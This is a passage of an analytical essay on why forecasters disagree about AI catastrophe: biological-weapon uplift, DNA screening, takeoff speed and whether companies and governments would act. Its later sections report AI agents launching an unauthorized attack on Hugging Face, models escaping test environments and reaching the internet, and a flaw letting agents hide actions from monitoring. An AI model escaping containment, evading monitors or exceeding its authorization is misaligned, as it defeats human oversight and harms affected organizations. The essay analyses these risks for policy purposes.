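CB-2 also matters more to someone worried about extinction. A model that helps novices make known weapons raises A and s, while one that helps experts invent new weapons could also raise d and e, because a new weapon might be worse than any existing one.

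### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Using laboratory results to predict deaths requires estimates of how many people would try to make a biological weapon and how well the rest of the world would respond. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected such estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

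Most of the experts expected this to take until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters take the test score less seriously now that a model has achieved it. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Their median forecast for 2028 was again a 0.3% chance of an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough because the respondents and wording were different, but it shows nothing like a fivefold increase.

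These forecasters expected 27% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate in that case was 0.7%.

A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only about double the risk of an outbreak. These numbers would fit if a third of the original 0.3% came from people whose chance of success rises fivefold, while the rest stayed the same: 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%. The rest could come from states, skilled scientists and laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted as human-caused. Making novices more capable would do little to change the risk from these sources.

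The forecasters expected success rates with AI of just 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. But they had overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, and the experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test.

In the earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into breaking their rules and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. Much of the disagreement about biological uplift is therefore about whether anyone will put such measures in place.

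### The distance between a terrible epidemic and extinction

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 83,000. Neither survey asked how likely such an epidemic is to end humanity. On that question, RAND's Michael Vermeer, who led the think tank's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI, sides with the optimists. He argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be much harder than many people suppose. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers thought extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, and they considered pandemics a more serious threat than nuclear war or climate change.

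A disease that killed 99% of the world's population would leave about 83 million people alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 830,000. Even the deadlier disease would meet Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe only if the population then failed to recover. McCaslin and colleagues' limit of 5,000 people is one survivor in about 1.7 million. Each further reduction is harder, because the people still alive tend to be the most isolated or the most resistant. Epidemics also slow when people see others dying and stop meeting.

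Pessimists answer that an AI, unlike a natural disease, might hunt down survivors, as one does with drones in the scenario *AI 2027*. As in the cyber case, an AI might also take power without killing everyone. Transformer cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, and Spain conquered their empire soon afterward, while many Aztecs were still alive.

Both replies involve an AI whose goal is to defeat humanity, so they are mainly about alignment. Such an AI would need laboratories and either robots or human helpers. Because it could choose skilled helpers, its chances of success would depend little on how much a chatbot helps a beginner. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

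The uplift trials are more direct evidence about human attackers, but few human attackers would want to kill everyone, including themselves. Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals depends on groups that want this. Such groups may exist, but a forecaster who thinks they are very rare will give e a low value for human attackers, however much AI helps them.

### How the definition changes the answer

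Suppose two people disagree about how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon. One thinks the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths will stay at 0.3%, and the other thinks AI has raised it to 1.5%. If the average epidemic of this kind killed ten million people, the first would expect 30,000 deaths a year and the second 150,000. The difference of 120,000 expected deaths a year is enough to justify spending a great deal on prevention.

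The next table carries both rates forward, unchanged, from 2027 to 2100. The values of e are invented for the example.

| What counts as catastrophe | Chance by 2100 at 0.3% a year | Chance by 2100 at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 20% | 67% |
| Extinction, if one such epidemic in 100 ends humanity | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| Extinction, if one such epidemic in 10,000 ends humanity | 0.0022% | 0.011% |

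Disagreement about how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon shifts the estimated probability of mass death by 47 percentage points, but shifts that of extinction by less than one point, even if one epidemic in a hundred would kill everyone. Someone could therefore be optimistic about extinction while giving mass death a 20% chance.

The definition affects the ratio less. Uplift multiplies the chance of extinction by about five in both of the lower rows, which would matter to an optimist whose total estimate is 0.12%. But moving from the bottom row to the one above it multiplies the chance by a hundred, so disagreement about e matters far more for extinction than disagreement about novices. This fits how the skeptics in the forecasting study answered the question about extinction-level technology.

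The calculation assumes that AI changes only how often epidemics happen. If AI made them five times as frequent and each one ten times as likely to end humanity, the chance of extinction would rise about fiftyfold. A pessimist who expects this should look for evidence that AI can create weapons much worse than the known ones, which the trial with novices did not test.

A looser definition doesn't necessarily make the two groups agree, either. Rosenberg and colleagues still found a wide gap when they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. The threshold probably has to fall to something like the 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts before biological uplift could explain much of a disagreement.

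### Defenses that computer security does not provide

Software companies can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. A vaccine takes much longer, because researchers have to develop and test it, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. An advantage for cyber defenders wouldn't shorten any of these steps or slow the disease in the meantime. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in a hundred days. An effective response that started twenty days earlier would begin with one-sixteenth as many cases.

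Biological defense therefore begins before an outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends a layered approach that restricts access to dangerous tools, screens the materials an attacker would need, detects misuse, and deters and responds to attacks.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders has recently become stricter. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the United States issued a policy on November 5, 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, both of which used to be voluntary. The requirements phase in over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that the agency responsible for it would have enough money.

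NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy covers only federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. The policy therefore falls short of the general legal requirement that the forecasters assumed when they put the risk at 0.4%. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and says foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both customers and orders by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

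Screening can't stop every attack, and it does nothing about natural epidemics. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help whatever causes an outbreak. AI may help too. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. An American startup, Radical Numerics, says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If such tools work, better AI could lower d even while raising s, as Buterin expects.

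The cyber balance still affects these defenses somewhat. If it favors attackers, they could tamper with a supplier's customer records or shut down a hospital's network during an epidemic, though people already vaccinated would keep their protection. Stronger cyber defense would make the records and the network safer, but it would not protect anyone from a disease that has no vaccine.

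## How fast AI becomes far more capable than people

Vaccines, alignment tests and new laws all take time to develop, so how well they protect people depends partly on how fast AI improves. Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from matching people to being far more capable, can matter more than the date when it first matches them. Suppose Carla expects AI to match people in 2030 and become far more capable over the next 30 years, while Dan expects it to match people only in 2059 and become far more capable within a year. Both expect AI far beyond human ability in 2060. But Carla expects people to have three decades to find mistakes in systems roughly as capable as themselves, while Dan expects them to have one year. They could agree on the cyber offense-defense balance and still disagree about this.

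### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual argument for a fast takeoff starts with AI systems doing AI research: better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It focuses on software because a company can start using an improved program almost immediately, while chips and data centers take years to build.

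The automated workforce could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what Chan and colleagues count as a day of human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. But this assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

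Even a huge workforce might not keep progress accelerating, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh the added effort against the growing difficulty using a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency doubles when the same work needs half as much computing power. Eth and Davidson also count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much useful output as halving the computing power would.

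Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes more effort than the last:

- effort for the next doubling, relative to the last = 2^(1/r)
- researchers available, relative to the last = 2
- time for the next doubling, relative to the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

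If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much effort and twice as long. The first doubling in the table takes six months, Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the pace with human researchers.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
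|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. If r stayed at 2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is impossible. Physical limits would eventually lower r, but nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

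Takeoff could be fast even if r is below 1. Millions of AI researchers might complete the first doubling in a month, even if later ones took longer. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down considerably. An optimist could therefore be right that the loop eventually slows and still see several years of progress in a single year.

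### What past progress says about r

Researchers can estimate r from human work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree mainly because the data and models behind such estimates are flawed.

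Using averages from this work, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. Under those averages, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is a generous figure, because in the standard economic model doubling the researchers at most doubles the pace. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the pace and r stays the same, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. This assumption matters, but much less than whether r is above 1.

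The estimates of r could also be too high because computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover. Some software improvements, including the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale, so researchers may have found them only because computing power was growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Allowing for a fixed stock of hardware, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 0.5 to 2, which is the whole range of the table. The evidence makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it is also consistent with a fizzle.

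### What could break the loop

AI systems doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If each discovery requires a large experiment, additional researchers will mostly spend their time waiting for computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are.

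Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on what they assumed researchers need. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, which keep growing, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Their evidence is too limited to settle the matter, because they had only 27 observations and assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

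Evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones would help most. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If most discoveries can be tested with so little computing power, a fixed stock of computers could support a lot of progress. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a company that can't tell in advance which will fail will still have to run the large experiments.

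Training also takes time, and the longest runs now last three months or more. If every generation needed three months, a company could complete four a year, and a thousandfold improvement in that year would require each generation to be 5.6 times as good as the last. Ord shows that progress can't shoot up toward infinity, as it does in the simplest models, unless the time each loop takes shrinks toward zero. He expects any period of accelerating growth to end when developers can't shorten the loop any further. Takeoff could still be very fast. A company could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, or keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

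A shortage of data could make AI improve much faster in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Models can learn mathematics and programming by attempting problems and checking the answers automatically, and AI research offers similar feedback. Biology often doesn't, because someone has to run an experiment on living things and wait for the results. AI might therefore far surpass people at designing AI well before it does so at designing viruses or vaccines.

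### How much of the research AI does now

AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research they have automated. Anthropic says that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

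This share can rise rapidly while the pace of progress changes only modestly. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, while people did the other 74% one task after another at their usual speed. The whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 95% of the work, research would go 20 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last tasks that people still do. Tasks that are hard to automate could therefore keep the takeoff slow for years, and progress could speed up suddenly once AI learned to do them.

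The calculation leaves out that AI also helps people with their share of the work, and that companies can move staff to whatever is holding them back. A more direct test is whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human researchers or more computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists judged that productivity gains were not yet large enough for this, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

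"Recursive self-improvement" refers to AI helping to build better AI, but two of the economists warn in a post for METR (2026) that people define the term very differently. Ord, for example, includes cases where people still do almost all the work. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that AI is helping, which nobody disputes.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea of when full automation might come. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would take, and found that it doubled about every seven months at first but has doubled about every three months since 2024. A system that can do a 16-hour task needs five more doublings to do one that takes 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Those doublings would take 15 months at the recent rate and almost three years at the older one. Extrapolating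 the recent trend, Chan and colleagues project that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

They call this tentative, with good reason. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete, and a model that does well on tests doesn't always make people more productive at work. A long project also requires choosing what to work on and noticing when the plan is wrong, which a test with a clear right answer may not measure. Someone could accept the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task and still expect AI research to be automated this decade, because a company can automate its own research without robots or anyone else's cooperation.

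### Why speed raises the risk

If a developer takes six months to trace a failure to its cause, AI will have advanced by another six months in the meantime. If progress were ten times faster, AI would have advanced by what now takes five years, and the system that failed might have helped design several successors. Ord warns that a single misaligned system doing AI research could deliberately corrupt every system that follows.

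A fast takeoff could defeat the optimists' plan to learn alignment through many small steps, because developers might have too little time between steps to discover what went wrong. If companies instead kept today's release intervals, each new model would be a much bigger jump in capability, and society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but it probably wouldn't speed up everything equally. AI research has many clear measures of success, while hidden goals are hard to measure, so automated researchers may improve a system's abilities faster than anyone can check its intentions. People who do less of the research may also lose the skill to judge it.

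Institutions could also struggle to keep up. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the 340 days in which the new American rules on synthetic DNA phase in would bring more than nine years of progress at today's pace. Computer security might cope better than vaccination, because attackers and defenders can both use faster AI. Cyber defenders could therefore keep their advantage through a fast takeoff even if biological defense fell far behind.

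Faster progress also makes a small lead matter more, as Buterin pointed out. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Such a lead could let one company or government overpower the others, even if its AI did exactly what it was told.

### Whether slow adoption protects

The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the world, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity. It accepts that models will improve faster as AI helps build them, but suggests that more capable AI may not remove the barriers to using it as easily as people assume. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy its regulator, and a smarter system doesn't shorten every one of those steps. Even very capable AI might take years to produce new technologies that depend on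 physical experiments and specialized materials.

Slow adoption is a strong reply to anyone who expects the whole economy to change within months. It is weaker against the feedback argument, because the company that makes a new AI system is the first to use it. Its software research can accelerate while hospitals are still installing the previous model. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the company's revenue, leaving it less to spend on research. That matters in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), where higher economic output pays for more research and helps keep growth accelerating. But the company could still use its existing computers to improve its software.

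80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes other feedback loops that might take five to twenty years instead of a few months. It argues that the case for them is stronger than many people realize, and that they could transform society even without superintelligence. At that pace, institutions would have some time to respond, but less than they had with electricity, which took generations to spread.

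How much slow adoption protects people depends on what a highly capable AI could do before society adopted it. If it needed control of factories, laboratories or weapons, their owners could withhold that control until they trusted it. If it could get what it needed by persuading a few people or by misusing its access at the company that built it, everyone else's caution would matter much less. Optimists and pessimists disagree about this, so they could agree on r and still give very different estimates.

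### How much of the gap is about timing

Rosenberg and colleagues found that their skeptics and concerned participants closely agreed on how likely powerful AI was to arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

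The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The typical skeptic therefore expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most mental work and AI displacing them in this way. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many less common tasks would still require people.

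The 405 years between the two dates reflect more than takeoff speed. A skeptic might expect AI to improve slowly, or to improve quickly while people keep control of it. The question also didn't ask whether the change would be bad, and some participants might have welcomed it.

The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm within a thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate had been about 167 times the skeptics'. The concerned group placed most of the thousand-year risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly.

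The questions covered different outcomes as well as different periods, so the answers don't show that the two groups mostly disagree about when AI will do its damage. The thousand-year question counted extinction, a misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI lowering human well-being to less than 4 on a scale of 10. Humanity could recover from a halved population, and well-being that low would not meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe.

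If the yearly risk were constant, the skeptics' 30% risk over a thousand years would imply about a 2.7% risk by 2100, so timing alone might explain a roughly elevenfold difference. But their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, more than twenty times lower still. The rest of the difference must come from the broader list of harms, or from skeptics expecting less risk in this century than in later ones. We can't tell from the published medians how much each explanation contributes, and many participants said they had little confidence in such distant forecasts.

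Differences over timing would still explain much of the disagreement. Someone who expects AI to take centuries to gain power can agree that it is dangerous but estimate a very low risk by 2100. That person may also doubt that people will use the extra time well, since the median skeptic still sees a 30% chance of severe harm.

The skeptics' small response to a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency suggests that they would not agree with the concerned group about this century even if they learned that takeoff will be fast. A skeptic who believed in a fast takeoff would still need reasons to think that AI would turn against people, that it could kill nearly all of them, and that nobody would stop it in time.

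## Whether companies and governments would act in time

Preventing an AI catastrophe takes four steps. Someone has to notice the danger, and the people with power to act have to agree that it is real. They then have to give up money or advantage to address it, and keep doing so while their rivals carry on as before. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance of completing all four would be 41%. At 95% each, it would be 81%. Secure computers help with the first step because they protect the records that investigators read, but the other three depend mostly on what people want and fear.

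### Precedents on both sides

Optimists expect warnings well before a catastrophe and expect people to respond. The L.A. Times reports their argument that earlier fears, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, mostly did not come true because people, governments and companies fixed problems as they emerged. Governments have sometimes limited even weapons they wanted. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

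In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two longtime skeptics of predictions of environmental catastrophe apply this lesson to AI. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies tend to be less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by giving hospitals backup power. Resilience requires less of institutions than a ban does, because a hospital benefits from backup power whether or not anyone agrees about AI, and a country that pays for it loses little if its rivals don't. But resilience is much less useful against an AI that takes control and keeps it, because society may have no chance to recover.

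Pessimists point to competition and weak enforcement. A company that stops alone gives up revenue, and a less careful company may take its place. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them. Pessimists also expect people to explain warnings away. Each incident has some local cause, such as a bad test or a misconfigured server, and fixing that cause can look like fixing the underlying problem.

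### Noticing a danger

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. It has now told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Companies can evidently find many incidents by searching afterward, but that is good enough only if nothing irreversible has happened by then.

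Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to work inside a company with an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such embedded evaluators in September.

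Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

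OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16, with four groups. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

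OpenAI had also fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of backing away from its promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Even the limited program should make it harder for OpenAI to miss a danger or keep quiet about one. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator reports something that would make a company lose a major product.

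### Agreeing that it is a danger

METR's first large investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic showed how hard it can be to reach agreement. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. If the acceleration continues, it would be an early sign of the feedback loop that pessimists fear.

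Anthropic had set a threshold in advance for AI speeding up AI development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve, the threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

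In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already reached it. The measurements can't settle the matter, because METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

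Most people also can't check the evidence for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help others do the same. But it means that competition can make it harder for people to agree about a danger, even before anyone has had to give anything up to address it.

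A threshold set in advance still helps, because Anthropic, METR and their critics can argue about a number instead of about whether to worry. They also share an interest in the subject, which legislators and rival companies may not. The essay in Breakthrough Journal compares incidents like the Hugging Face attack to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. According to the essay, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

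That fairly describes most of the incidents so far, but it would also describe almost any warning early enough to be useful, because developers look for failures in tests. If people won't act on a failure until it happens in a released product, they lose much of the time that early testing was supposed to provide. An optimist can answer that a failure that never recurs outside tests is a reason to worry less. A few more years of widespread use will either make that answer much stronger or show that it is plainly wrong.

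### Acting at a cost

OpenAI has paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and moved between systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

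To an optimist, the company did what it should. It found a problem, stopped expensive work without a court order, looked for further problems and fixed them. It also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1, giving up a chance to sell a new product. A few years ago, many pessimists would have doubted that a leading company would do any of this.

To a pessimist, two pauses in three months mean that the first one did not fix everything. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October neither group had verified the fixes.

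A pause is evidence about both how dangerous the systems are and how willing the company is to stop. It can reassure someone who already expected AI agents to escape, because they learn mainly that OpenAI will stop for a while. It can also alarm someone who had assumed that OpenAI's containment worked, because they learn mainly that it didn't. Neither person is reasoning badly. The same person can also have both reactions, and their overall estimate might then barely change.

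Neither pause tested whether a company would make a large sacrifice. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. It would be harder for a company to stop for a year over a problem with no known fix while a competitor released something better.

### Keeping to it while rivals do not

Anthropic has already said how it would approach that case. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Pessimists can reasonably call this a failure of the fourth step, written into policy before anyone had tested it. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, each will wait for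 the others, and restraint will have to come from an agreement or a law.

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' co-founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. In September they got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Six technology companies agreed to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

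At a meeting in December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meeting these deadlines would show that the companies will pay for oversight when their main competitors do too, but not that any of them would stop if an auditor advised it.

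Enforcement may come from elsewhere in the government. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and the head of a new federal task force, Jay Clayton, said in an interview that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of October 4, or around the beginning of February. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would have to pay for, but a company can't pay for an existential catastrophe after it happens.

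The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine is about 11 days of sales, which a company might accept to stay ahead. An order to withdraw a model would hurt the company much more. The main uncertainties are whether the Commission would give such an order for a popular American model that European businesses relied on, and whether it could do anything about a dangerous model that the developer used only internally.

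American states are adding outside checks. Illinois has an audit law, and in September California created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to verify AI systems. Audits can make a known danger harder to ignore. They help less with the last two steps, because someone still has to act on a bad report, and a state that acts alone may worry about driving companies away.

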